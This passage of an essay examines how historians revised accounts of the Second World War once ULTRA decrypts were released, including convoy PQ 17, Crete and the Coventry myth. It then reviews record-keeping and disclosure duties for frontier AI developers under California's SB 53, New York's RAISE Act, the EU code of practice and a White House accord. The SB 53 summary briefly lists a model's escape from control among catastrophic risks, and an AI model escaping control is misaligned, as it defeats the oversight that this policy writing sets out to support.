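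The new evidence counted both for and against Rommel. Before his attack at Medenine in Tunisia in March 1943, a message setting out his intentions reached Montgomery at about the same time as Rommel's own superior. Hinsley thought other sources would have been enough to warn the British, but Rommel still deserves some allowance because his opponents were reading his orders. ULTRA had also once worked in his favour. In March 1941 he ignored an order to wait until May before attacking, and the British were not expecting him because they had read the order.

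Rommel also had intelligence from intercepted messages. In the autumn of 1941 Italian agents opened a safe in the American embassy in Rome, photographed a code book and put it back. The American military attaché in Cairo, Colonel Bonner Fellers, used the same code for his long and well-informed reports on the British army. According to Hinsley, the Germans read these reports from January to June 1942. One report gave away British commando raids on nine airfields, and the raids failed. The Americans changed the code around 25 June, and less than a week later Rommel ran into troops at El Alamein that he did not know were there.

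So some of what had looked like Rommel's instinct was good intelligence, though writers can overdo this explanation too. An essay on the CIA's website attributes Rommel's success in the desert battles of November 1941, when he "always did the right thing at the right time", to the attaché's telegrams, but according to Hinsley's dates the Germans were not yet reading them.

Few historians of the desert war revised their books systematically. Campbell mentions Correlli Barnett, who reissued *The Desert Generals* in 1983, twenty-three years after it first appeared. He kept the original chapters and added a postscript to each, based largely on Hinsley's official history.

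### The Atlantic

Historians of the U-boat war had more to revise, because most had assumed that the German naval ciphers were secure. Rohwer admitted that he had written this himself in 1960. Historians generally believed that the Allies could read German naval signals only while a captured set of keys remained valid. Otherwise, they discussed radio direction-finding, which locates a ship from its transmissions even if no one can read them. Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, still considered the ciphers secure in the 1975 edition of his memoirs.

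In May 1941 the British captured code books and lists of daily settings from a German weather ship and a submarine, U-110. From the start of June, Bletchley Park could read naval Enigma, and the Admiralty used the decrypts to route convoys around waiting U-boats. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June, and 120,000 tons a month from July to December, with a total of 62,000 in November. Hinsley repeated an estimate that the rerouting saved about 350 ships.

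Evasive routing cannot account for the whole fall in shipping losses from 282,000 tons to 62,000. During those months Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean, and in November it temporarily withdrew from the north Atlantic. Hinsley could reply that ULTRA caused the transfer too, by helping the British sink so many of Rommel's supply ships.

At the end of January 1942 the German navy introduced a new cipher for U-boats at sea, and Bletchley Park could not read it until December. This intelligence blackout accounts for only part of the year's heavy shipping losses. For months the U-boats hunted mainly off the American coast, where the United States had refused to adopt convoys. The Admiralty's intelligence centre had used ULTRA to warn Washington that they were coming. The blackout did its clearest damage in the autumn, when the U-boats returned to the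 convoy routes and the British could no longer steer ships around them.

Bletchley Park broke the new cipher in December 1942, and sinkings dropped until the end of February. In March they rose almost to a level Britain could not have sustained, although the codebreakers were reading the traffic for much of the month. There were now so many U-boats that a convoy steering away from one group was likely to meet another. Deutsch adds that the codebreakers took ten days to overcome a change to the Enigma machine that month.

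The Allies then stopped relying on evasion and began attacking the U-boats. Long-range aircraft covered the mid-ocean gap that air patrols had been unable to reach, escorts received better radar and direction-finding sets, and groups with aircraft carriers hunted the U-boats. Losses in convoy fell by two thirds, and in May Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the north Atlantic. Hinsley thought ULTRA was solely responsible for the success of evasive routing. He considered it only one cause of the victory in 1943, but an enormous influence because the Allies used it to decide where to send the new ships and aircraft. Postwar historians had therefore been right about the radar and the aircraft, but had not known one of the reasons they worked so well.

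The German navy had been reading British signals too. According to Rohwer's figures, which Deutsch repeats, it intercepted and deciphered 175 messages to or from Allied convoys in the first twenty days of March 1943, but only ten in time to be useful. The number of decrypts is therefore a poor measure of their effect unless one also knows when they arrived.

### Normandy

ULTRA explained how the British knew that the Germans believed Britain's double agents, a question Masterman's 1972 book had left open. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies invented an American army group in England and made it appear to be preparing to cross the Channel at its narrowest point. For weeks after the real landing, a large German army stayed north of the Seine waiting for the invented one. Throughout, the Allies could check whether the Germans still believed the story by reading their messages.

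ULTRA also helped the Allies work out the enemy's order of battle, a list of the opposing units, their strength and their positions. Planners had calculated in 1943 how many German divisions the landing could survive. Until the end of that year, they could not learn from ULTRA whether there would be more, because German forces in the west were using telephone and telegraph lines. In January 1944 the Allies doubled the length of the front they meant to attack, using evidence from agents, the resistance, captured documents and photographs.

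ULTRA's contribution grew during the spring. In March Bletchley Park broke the cipher used between Berlin and the German commander in the west. In the second half of May, decrypts showed reinforcements moving into Normandy, in time for the Allies to change their plans for Utah beach. By the time the invasion fleet sailed, the Allies had identified and located the 58 German divisions in the west with only two significant errors.

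The Allies knew that the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the Caen area but not exactly where it was, and Hinsley considered this the decisive reason they failed to take the city in the first two days. They also did not know that the 352nd Infantry Division was on the coast, where it held up the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. Hinsley used these two gaps to suggest how much the Allies gained from correctly locating the other divisions on the list. This is one of his better arguments because it draws on what actually happened when the Allies met two divisions they had misplaced.

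Deutsch went further and argued that ULTRA practically dictated the choice of Normandy. If the Allies had landed at the narrowest part of the Channel, the Germans would have had little reason to expect a second invasion farther west, and would have sent everything to meet the first. The deception, which depended on ULTRA, could therefore protect only a landing in Normandy. This is plausible, but Deutsch conceded that the records were too incomplete to show whether the planners had reasoned in this way. He doubted that the records ever would, because most people at the meetings could not be told about ULTRA and so it would not appear in the minutes. The American historian Telford Taylor thought ULTRA had no recognisable influence on strategic decisions.

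### The Ardennes

In December 1944 the Germans surprised the Allies with a large attack through the Ardennes forest. Hitler had banned radio messages about the preparations. Deutsch blamed the surprise on overreliance on ULTRA, which had been right so often that Allied intelligence staffs paid too little attention to other sources, though these gave adequate signs of the attack. He thought the radio silence itself should have worried them.

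Hinsley said the Allies might have avoided the reverse "if Ultra had been more carefully considered", which implies that the decrypts contained something useful. In his account the staffs read ULTRA badly, whereas in Deutsch's they trusted it too much. Both accounts make the Allied commanders look worse than if nobody could have foreseen the attack. A historian who could see only the ULTRA file might still miss half of Deutsch's case, because the neglected warnings would be in other files.

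### Putting ULTRA in and taking it out again

Hinsley's distinction gave historians two tasks, which were to trace ULTRA's direct influence on the war and to judge what would have happened without it. The older histories already included results of ULTRA, such as the safe arrival of convoys in late 1941, but ULTRA was missing from them as a cause. The first task was to add it to those accounts, using the decrypts and the orders that followed them.

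The historian's other task was to judge ULTRA's effect on the war as a whole, which meant imagining how events would have gone without it. Hinsley thought this necessary because historians cannot tell from the number of ships saved in 1941 how much saving them mattered. This kind of reasoning is weaker because no archive holds records of what would have happened.

His own attempt to describe the war without ULTRA required one supposition after another. He argued that Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942 and that the Allies would have cleared North Africa at least a year later than they did. If they had given up on the Mediterranean to concentrate on France, they would still have had to beat the U-boats first, which would have taken longer without ULTRA, and the invasion might have been delayed until 1946. He acknowledged that they might have shortened the delay by taking ships and men from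 the Pacific, but argued that even an invasion in the spring of 1945 would have met completed coastal defences, new types of submarine and jet aircraft. He stopped short of estimating what the Soviet Union would have done by then and whether the Allies would have used the atomic bomb.

Each of these steps is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on all of them. In a hypothetical argument with four steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are right is about 41 per cent. Hinsley tried to limit this problem by staying as close as he could to what ULTRA had demonstrably done.

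Historians who accept that ULTRA shortened the war have disagreed about how much. Campbell wrote in 1988 that it shortened the war by many months, and arguably by a year or more. The official history's figure was two to four years. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, told the BBC in *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that codebreaking hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as some earlier estimates. More documents are unlikely to settle a disagreement like this, though they could correct the account of a convoy battle.

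### How much had to be rewritten

When Winterbotham revealed ULTRA in 1974, many people said the history of the war would have to be rewritten from the beginning. Some said ULTRA had won the war, and others attributed Allied disasters, such as the bombing of Coventry, to supposed efforts to protect the source.

In a talk in December 1976, Kahn, the historian of codebreaking, rejected the larger claims about ULTRA. He called intelligence a "secondary factor" and said the Allies would have won even if their intelligence had been the worst and the enemy's the best, because they had more men, more industry, better government and more realistic leaders. He said ULTRA became useful once the Allies had the power to exploit it. Deutsch expected more from the new evidence. He thought that even if it mainly changed the "why" of history, historians would have to rewrite old chapters and add new ones.

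Kahn and Deutsch disagreed less than they seem to, because they asked different questions. Industry and manpower can explain why Germany lost the war without explaining why Rommel ran out of petrol in a particular week. Hinsley agreed with Kahn that the Allies would have won without ULTRA, but thought it had changed the course of several campaigns. Kahn and Deutsch were both guessing, since most of the documents were still closed.

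In 1988, after eleven years of releases, Campbell reported that historians generally dismissed the forecasts of wholesale revision as an over-reaction. Two historians had recently published an admired history of the Italian campaign that mentioned ULTRA no more than three times. The releases had changed accounts of the naval war most, partly because ships at sea depend on radio, and accounts of the air war least. Campbell thought the difference in economic and military strength had decided the war, a view close to Kahn's.

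His survey also shows that most publications still came from the government or from people who had worked on ULTRA, and that few independent historians had produced a serious alternative interpretation. Agreement among official and insider accounts is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had checked the files separately.

Later work was more sceptical. W.J.R. Gardner's *Decoding History* (1999) reassessed the Atlantic campaign. According to *Derek Law's Bibliography*, it concluded that ULTRA was useful and "very occasionally crucial", but only one part of a complicated campaign. Bell (2001), reviewing the book, wrote that historians had frequently inflated ULTRA's significance in the rush to write about it. O'Hara and Cernuschi (2013) made a similar complaint about the Mediterranean. Ferris, who had extensive though not unlimited access to GCHQ's files, writes of a "cult of Bletchley"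 that has protected the agency and helped its reputation. The official history apparently did the secret services some good, as the government had hoped in 1969.

### What this means for premises 2 and 3

When the ULTRA records opened, historians revised many of their explanations of the war's campaigns. Some of those revisions affected what they thought of a commander, as with Rommel's failure to achieve surprise or Churchill's impatience with Auchinleck. Others did not, since learning that ULTRA guided the attacks on a convoy does not show that anyone decided well or badly. The campaigns therefore only partly support the second premise, that historians changed their verdicts on wartime decisions.

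The third premise, that the changes corrected old errors without introducing new ones, is false for the first few years. Winterbotham's mistakes, the stories about Coventry and the inflated claims about ULTRA's role in the Atlantic were all new errors, and some lasted for decades. People tend to overrate newly released evidence, and the ships, aircraft and factories described in the older histories still mattered. The premise is more accurate over a longer period, because other historians could read the signals and dispute the first accounts of them.

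Opening one side's files can also leave a mistake uncorrected, as the case of the Italian codebreakers shows. If an AI developer opened its safety records, researchers might find every test its staff ran and still not learn what a rival company or outside attacker had discovered about the same model.

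## Wartime decisions judged again

To judge a single wartime decision, a historian needs more exact evidence than a history of the campaign contains. The historian mostly needs to know what the person decided, what the first published accounts said about the decision, what information had reached the person by the hour of the decision, and what historians think now. The hour matters because a person cannot be faulted for missing a warning that arrived afterwards, however clear it was.

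### Convoy PQ 17

Convoy PQ 17 left Iceland on 27 June 1942 with thirty-six merchant ships carrying tanks, aircraft and other supplies to the Soviet Union. Its route ran between the Arctic ice and northern Norway, where the Germans had bombers, U-boats and a squadron led by the battleship *Tirpitz*. On the evening of 4 July Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the professional head of the Royal Navy, ordered the convoy to scatter and each ship to make its own way to Russia. He thought the *Tirpitz* was about to attack, but it was still at anchor in a fjord. The convoy had lost three ships before the order, and aircraft and U-boats sank about twenty more over the next few days.

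In the 1950s Stephen Roskill, the navy's official historian, called the wisdom of the order to scatter the convoy "doubtful from the start" in his chapter *Home Waters and the Arctic*. Pound had gambled that scattering would do less damage than an attack by surface ships, although no such attack had begun. German warships had usually kept away from convoys with strong escorts, and Roskill thought the Admiralty could have worked out that the *Tirpitz* would do the same. A 1957 reviewer in *The Spectator* had thought Pound quietly competent but lowered his opinion after reading this. He believed Admiral Tovey, who commanded the Home Fleet, would probably have brought most of the convoy in if Pound had left him in charge.

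According to Sparkes (2024), in *Arctic Convoys*, Roskill knew about ULTRA but could not mention it, so he wrote only of "our intelligence". His readers learned that the Admiralty knew the *Tirpitz* had reached Altafjord, in the far north of Norway, but not how it knew or that its own intelligence officers thought she had stayed there.

Historians could start to check this once the naval decrypts opened. In February 1979 Patrick Beesly, who had worked in the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre, wrote to Roskill with a list of the PQ 17 decrypts at the Public Record Office. The National Maritime Museum in Greenwich now holds the letter in a folder catalogued as *Essays on naval intelligence and Convoy PQ 17*. The timeline below follows Vego's *The Destruction of Convoy PQ17* (2016), except for the sailing of the *Tirpitz*, which comes from Roskill.

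| Time | What the Admiralty learned or did, and what the Germans did |
|---|---|
| 4 July, about 7 pm | The Operational Intelligence Centre hears that codebreakers have solved the settings for the 24 hours that ended at noon. |
| 7.18 pm | A signal informs Tovey that the *Tirpitz* reached Altafjord at 9 am and that her destroyers were to refuel at once. |
| 8 pm | The new decrypts begin to arrive. |
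| 8.30 pm | Pound meets his staff. They conclude that an attack could come at any time after 2 am. |
| 8.31 pm | A decrypt of a German message timed 11.30 am arrives. It informed the U-boats that no German surface ships were in their area. |
| 9.11 pm | Pound orders the cruisers near the convoy to withdraw westward at high speed. |
| 9.23 pm | He orders the convoy to disperse. |
| 9.36 pm | He changes "disperse" to "scatter". |
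| 5 July, 2.38 am | Tovey receives a signal that nobody knows whether the German ships have sailed, but that they probably had not done so before noon on the 4th. |
| After 11 am | The *Tirpitz* sails, once Hitler has given permission. She turns back that evening. |

Norman Denning, the leading analyst at the Operational Intelligence Centre, wanted to add a sentence to the 7.18 signal saying that the *Tirpitz* seemed to still be in the fjord. The sentence was cut after a discussion with Pound.

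Denning's case rested largely on things that had not happened. The German command ashore had sent the *Tirpitz* signals when she went out in March, but this time there were none. The Germans had not warned their U-boats to keep clear of the convoy, and their radio traffic since noon had been ordinary. British and Russian submarines off the coast had reported nothing, although German destroyers would have swept the area for them before she left. The Germans had also mistakenly reported a battleship with the British cruisers, and they did not know where the Home Fleet was. Denning thought they would not risk the *Tirpitz* until they knew.

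Pound asked whether Denning could assure him that the Tirpitz was still at anchor. Denning answered that he could not, and that he would know only after she had left, but he said she would not leave in the next few hours. *A Bloody Business* (Liardet, 2026), a review of John Henshaw's book about convoy PQ 17, attributes the difficulty to Pound wanting positive evidence when Denning had only negative evidence. Denning always regretted that he had not been more forceful.

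Decrypts do not record conversations, so the wording of this one presumably comes from memory, and Denning had good reason to go over it for years. Where it took place is also uncertain. Vego writes that Pound went to Bletchley Park that evening, whereas Liardet puts him at the Operational Intelligence Centre, which is easier to reconcile with a staff meeting at 8.30. Liardet also writes that Pound's advisers at that meeting opposed dispersing the convoy, but Roskill found that people's memories differed on whether anyone had objected.

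Denning's superior, Jock Clayton, returned from the meeting at about 9.30 and told his staff that the convoy had to disperse because the *Tirpitz* had sailed. They disagreed and persuaded him to go back and argue. By then Pound had made up his mind, the cruisers had been ordered to withdraw, and the first order to the convoy had gone out.

This evidence shows much of what Pound knew. He had no report that the *Tirpitz* had sailed, and the people who followed her most closely thought she had not. But the decrypts also give him a partial defence. They ran only to noon, and the message that arrived at 8.31 did not change the assessment, because his staff had already assumed that the destroyers would be refuelling until about then. Mulholland (2024), in *Arctic Convoys*, reviewing a book by the Bletchley Park historian David Kenyon, notes that changes in the German settings often left the Allies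 unable to read messages for a day or more.

Denning had told Pound that if the *Tirpitz* put to sea, they would know within four to six hours. The Admiralty reckoned she needed no more than ten hours to reach the convoy. On those figures, Pound could have waited for news and still had perhaps four hours to scatter the ships. But waiting would have meant risking the convoy on Denning's estimate when Bletchley Park could not yet read that afternoon's messages. The Vice Chief of Naval Staff had also pointed out that the convoy would have less room to scatter the further east it went.

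Whether the order to scatter was reasonable depends on the odds of an attack and on how many ships Pound expected to lose with each choice. Suppose, for illustration, that all thirty remaining merchant ships would have been sunk if the *Tirpitz* had caught them together, and that aircraft and U-boats would have sunk five of them if it had stayed away. If Pound expected to lose ten ships by scattering, it was the better choice whenever the chance of an attack was above one in five. If he had expected to lose twenty, roughly the number actually lost, the chance would have had to be above three in five. The decrypts are evidence about the odds, but not about how many ships he expected to lose. He and his staff wrongly believed that ships had a better chance of escape the more widely they spread out.

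Another part of Roskill's criticism never depended on ULTRA. The three signals went out within twenty-five minutes, and the last was marked more urgent than the second. The commanders at sea naturally thought the *Tirpitz* was about to appear over the horizon. The Admiralty had asked for high speed because of U-boats on the cruisers' route, "scatter" was a technical correction, and the higher priority seems to have been a mistake. Vego adds that Rear-Admiral Hamilton, who commanded the cruisers, would have stayed until the convoy had spread out had he known the Admiralty knew no more than he did. Tovey thought the Admiralty should have sent the information, with a recommendation if it liked, and left the decision to the commander at sea.

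Some of the corrections came from ordinary government papers. Pound told the Cabinet on 1 August that, according to intelligence received on the night of 3 July, the *Tirpitz* had slipped past British submarines and could attack on the morning of the 5th. Roskill could not confirm that such precise intelligence had existed. Churchill later wrote that he learned only after the war that the orders came from Pound. But according to the record of the same Cabinet meeting, Pound reported that the Admiralty had given them, and Roskill concluded that Churchill's memory had failed him.

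Historians who have the decrypts still disagree about Pound. Vego calls the reasoning behind the order faulty, because aircraft and U-boats had already shown that they could easily sink ships sailing alone. A reviewer in *The Naval Review* thinks the intelligence strongly suggested that no surface attack was imminent. According to Mulholland, Kenyon is scrupulously fair to Pound but does not fully exonerate him. Hugh Sebag-Montefiore goes further in defending Pound in *Battle of the Arctic*, his recent history of the Arctic convoys. A review in *Aspects of History* says the book offers a "spirited defence" of the order as sensible given the intelligence Pound had. Liardet (2025) says it softens the blame because much of that intelligence was equivocal.

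The files show that Pound overruled his experts, but some historians now judge him less harshly because the files also show how little anyone in London could be sure of that evening. Historians still disagree about his decision, though they now have better evidence for judging it.

An outsider reading an AI developer's internal safety record might look for something like Denning's missing sentence, a specialist's doubt that was cut from the text after he had spoken to the man in charge.

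### Freyberg on Crete

Major-General Bernard Freyberg, a New Zealander, commanded the Allied troops on Crete in May 1941 and had to divide them between the north-coast airfields and the beaches. German paratroops landed on 20 May, and that night New Zealand troops withdrew from the hill above the airfield at Maleme. The Germans flew in reinforcements, Freyberg's counter-attack came too late to recover the airfield, and by the end of the month the Allies were evacuating the island.

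The early accounts focused on the defenders' shortage of aircraft, heavy weapons and radios, and on the slow response at Maleme. They could not discuss the extensive warning Freyberg had received. Hinsley said that the British had decrypted full details of the German plan in good time, and that this had not saved Crete but had made its capture a Pyrrhic victory for Germany. Once historians knew about the warning, they had to explain why Freyberg had not put more troops at Maleme or counter-attacked there sooner.

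Freyberg's son Paul offered one explanation in a 1991 biography. He wrote that General Wavell, the commander-in-chief in the Middle East, had forbidden Freyberg to act on ULTRA unless another source confirmed it. In this account, Freyberg knew that Maleme was in danger but could not move troops there because that might have revealed the secret intelligence.

The claim that Freyberg could not reinforce Maleme without exposing ULTRA fits the rule that commanders needed another source to account for their actions, but it is less convincing for an airfield. Any general who expected paratroops would defend the places where transport aircraft could land, so the Germans need not have concluded from a few more battalions at Maleme that their ciphers were broken. The claim also depends heavily on what Freyberg said privately, long after the battle. A written order from Wavell would be much better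 evidence.

Antony Beevor, in a history of the battle also published in 1991, argued that Freyberg had misread a signal that reached him on 21 May, when he still had a chance of retaking Maleme. The signal mentioned an airborne landing and an attack on Canea, the main town in that part of the island, and then a landing from small ships. Beevor thought Freyberg had read these as a single attack, expected a large force to land from the sea near Canea, and so kept troops on the coast whom he needed at the airfield.

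Freyberg had some reason to worry about the sea. The Germans were sending troops in small boats, and the Royal Navy broke up one of their convoys that night. On Beevor's reading, Freyberg misjudged the size of the danger and where it would fall. That is a less serious error than imagining an invasion nobody had planned, though it may have led to the loss of the airfield.

If Wavell's orders kept Freyberg from acting on the signal, much of the blame belongs to Wavell and to the rules for protecting ULTRA. If Freyberg misread the signal, the blame is mostly his, with some for whoever drafted such an easily misread message. He may also have both misread the signal and been under orders to protect the source.

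More decrypts would help little here. Historians can read what Bletchley Park sent to Crete, and they know where the troops were. They disagree about what Wavell told Freyberg and what Freyberg understood, neither of which is in the incoming signals. A staff officer's note of how Freyberg explained his orders on 21 May might do more to settle the question.

### Winterbotham, Cave Brown and the trouble with memory

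F.W. Winterbotham ran the distribution of ULTRA. In his review of Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*, Tordella gave him full credit for the system and acknowledged that the book resembled the truth in outline, but called it "a prolific source of misinformation". Winterbotham had attributed the American success at Midway to the Japanese navy's use of Enigma machines, which it never used. He also described a single deciphering device, a "bronze goddess", that nobody Tordella knew from Bletchley Park had ever heard of. By 1944 the British had almost two hundred machines for finding Enigma settings.

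Most of these mistakes concern matters outside Winterbotham's job. Tordella wondered whether Winterbotham had ever entered the place where the codebreakers worked.

Mistakes about cause are harder to catch. According to Deutsch, Winterbotham held that a decrypted signal from the German general Rundstedt had persuaded Lord Gort, the British commander in France, to head for the coast in 1940 and begin the evacuation from Dunkirk. Hinsley said that the British could not make practical use of the decrypts in that campaign because they did not yet have the expertise or secure enough communications. Someone who remembers passing on an important message and what the general did soon afterwards can easily assume that one caused the other. Checking Winterbotham's claim would require knowing when the message reached Gort and when he made his decision.

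Anthony Cave Brown, a journalist who had not worked on ULTRA, wrote in *Bodyguard of Lies* (1975) that a Polish Jew had offered his knowledge of Enigma to the British in 1938 and had then built them a replica in London. Ronald Lewin, who interviewed many veterans for his book, wrote that the Polish cipher bureau had revealed its work in July 1939 and that a replica had travelled to England in a French diplomatic pouch. In *Ultra in the Battle of Britain*, a study for the US Army War College, Smith (1980) compared the two versions to show how badly the published accounts conflicted. Historians have since accepted that the Poles shared their work in 1939.

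Secrecy made such errors unusually hard to correct, because the people who knew better could not say so publicly. Readers had also just learned that the British government had kept an enormous secret for thirty years, which gave them good reason to distrust the older histories and made them more willing to believe that ULTRA explained whatever had puzzled them about the war.

### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

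On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Coventry and killed more than five hundred people. Winterbotham wrote that a decrypt had named the city that afternoon and that the government had decided not to issue a warning, to protect ULTRA. Cave Brown gave a fuller account, in which Churchill knew of the danger beforehand and let the raid go ahead. Campbell called this possibly the most notorious of the conspiracy theories that followed the disclosure of ULTRA.

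The evidence of what had reached Churchill does not support the accusation. Decrypts had given a few days' notice of a very large raid code-named Moonlight Sonata, but they did not identify Coventry in a way that the analysts understood. The Air Staff thought London or the south-east more likely. On the afternoon of the 14th Churchill set out for the country and then turned back, apparently because he believed that London was the target. The RAF seems to have worked out the real target later that day, hours before the raid, but from the radio beams that guided the bombers rather than from ULTRA.

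The story that Churchill sacrificed Coventry to protect ULTRA depends on what he knew, so dated records can disprove it. If he had not learned from ULTRA that Coventry was the target, he could not have made that choice. Readers then need not guess at his character or motives, or decide whether it could ever be right to let a city burn to protect a source.

Hinsley answered Cave Brown in an appendix of about twenty pages in the first volume of the official history. Campbell suggests that the conspiracy stories may have encouraged the government to publish it. But readers could not check his answer against the closed files. Smith noted in 1980 that the decrypts from the Battle of Britain, the air battle earlier in 1940, were still closed. A government history would have done little to reassure readers who already suspected the government of lying.

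### Why Dowding lost his post

Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding commanded the RAF's fighters during the Battle of Britain and lost his post in November 1940, soon after winning it. According to Winterbotham, this was because Dowding had based decisions on ULTRA and could not say so when other officers attacked his tactics. As Deutsch put it, this "delivered him up to his critics".

Deutsch then used the story, which was one man's recollection, as evidence for a general claim about how Britain survived in 1940. He reasoned that if Dowding's main decisions really came from ULTRA, it could hardly have played only a minor role in the battle. He kept the claim conditional and advised treating the whole subject as tentative until the documents were open.

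Tordella made a similar claim while correcting Winterbotham's mistakes, writing that decrypts, when available, had helped to decide where the RAF positioned its fighters and how many it sent up. He was an expert on codebreaking but had no special knowledge of how Fighter Command had used the results. Smith tried to test this claim by interviewing British authorities and reading the open files. He concluded that ULTRA had been significant, but he could not tell whether it had mattered more than radar or low-grade radio intercepts.

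Hinsley, who had seen the closed files, was much blunter, saying in 1992 that there was "no substance" to claims that ULTRA had been of value in the Battle of Britain. If he was right, Dowding had no great secret to withhold from his critics. The most direct test of his claim would be a dated list of who received ULTRA in the summer of 1940 and what they received.

The decrypts can rule out Winterbotham's explanation of why Dowding was removed, but even a complete set would not reveal the real reasons. His critics had argued for months that he should send up fighters in larger formations, the RAF was failing to stop night bombers, and he had been due to retire. Evidence of which reasons counted with the ministers and officers who removed him would have to come from their own minutes and letters, and people do not always write down their real reasons for getting rid of a colleague.

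### The German police decrypts

In 1941 German police units followed the army into the Soviet Union and shot very large numbers of Jews. Their commanders reported some of the killings by radio, and Bletchley Park read many of the messages. These were in hand ciphers rather than Enigma, so they were not strictly ULTRA, but the British kept them just as secret. They stayed closed to the public until May 1997, long after the naval signals had opened. The Independent's *Decrypts reopen Holocaust debate* (1997) predicted that they would revive the argument about how much Churchill and other Allied leaders had known of the early killings. John Fox, a historian who had seen some of the files, told the paper that they gave the impression of "a huge military operation".

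Earlier arguments about what the Allies knew had focused on 1942, when reports of a plan to exterminate the Jews of Europe reached London and Washington. The Allies publicly condemned the plan that December. The decrypts moved part of the question back to the summer of 1941, when British intelligence was reading the killers' own figures, often soon after the killings. No one could dismiss these figures as rumours or as propaganda from a government in exile.

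One large public hint had appeared at the time. In a broadcast on 24 August 1941, Churchill spoke of scores of thousands of executions by German police troops. He described the victims as Russian patriots defending their soil and did not mention Jews. The decrypts suggest that he had read the number, which a historian without them might have taken for wartime rhetoric.

A Bletchley Park summary from September stated that the police were killing every Jew who fell into their hands, that readers should understand this by now, and that the killings would no longer be reported specially unless someone asked. In this case the archive preserves an interpretation as well as the raw messages, which is more than historians have for Freyberg on Crete. The summary shows that British intelligence had reached this conclusion by September and had sent it to people outside Bletchley Park.

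It is harder to tell how those people interpreted the decrypts. Someone could know in September 1941 that German police were massacring Jews in Russia and Ukraine without realising that Germany intended to kill all the Jews of Europe, and historians still argue about when German leaders decided to do so. The decrypts also don't show why Churchill left the Jews out of his broadcast. He may have wanted to protect the source, to encourage the Soviet Union, or to avoid seeming to fight the war on behalf of the Jews. The fear of losing the source had some basis, since a few weeks after the broadcast the German police command told its units to stop reporting executions by radio.

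It is even harder to judge whether the Allies could have saved anyone by speaking more plainly. Their armies were far from the killings in 1941. A clear warning might have persuaded some people to flee or hide, but to estimate how many, historians would need to know who would have heard and believed it and where they could have gone.

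## What AI developers must write down, keep and disclose

Historians can still argue about Pound's order to scatter convoy PQ 17 because British officials wrote their signals down, kept them and eventually let outsiders read them. For anyone to argue in the same way about the release of an AI model, its developer would have to do the same. California law already requires some of this, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have also made promises under a European code of practice and to the White House.

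### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without human supervision, or a model's escape from control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside this definition.

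A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits these risks. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may include this report in the system card.

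The act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. To apply the exception, a court would need to know what the company's staff knew when they made the statement, and most of the evidence would be in internal records that the act does not require the company to keep.

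Other documents go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature exempted both kinds of document from public-records requests because, it said, they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That danger may fade, as the danger of admitting that Enigma was insecure did, but the act sets no end date for the exemption.

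Only one clause requires developers to keep anything. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act does not say when the five years begin, though the natural reading seems to be the date of publication. Its penalty clause covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but does not mention failure to keep the unredacted information.

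### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

Before New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, took effect, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with one modelled closely on California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also have the same five-year rule for redacted text. New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

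The amendment dropped the audit clause, which had included a stronger duty to keep records. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the earlier version required an independent audit every year. The developer would have had to publish a redacted summary of the audit and keep it for the life of the model plus five years.

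Published accounts disagree about how long the earlier version required developers to keep their full safety protocols. Davis Wright Tremaine gives five years, while the trade publication PYMNTS gives the deployment period plus five years. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also tied the period to how long the model was available. If the period is a fixed five years from publication and a model stays in use longer than that, its developer can discard the redacted parts of the safety case while customers are still using the model.

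New York also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from its freedom of information law. The exemption for the summaries cites section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. This looks like a mistake in adapting California's text, and someone seeking the summaries might try to exploit it. The New York State Senate bill also allows the office that administers the act to consider further reporting or publication requirements, so regulators could make more information public without a new statute.

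### Promises to European regulators and the White House

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it must write model reports for regulators. Charnock and colleagues quote the code's requirement that a report describe how the company has used and expects to use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose or make public. Two companies could therefore file reports that differ greatly in detail.

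In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it. An independent board committee is to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that someone fixes the problems they find.

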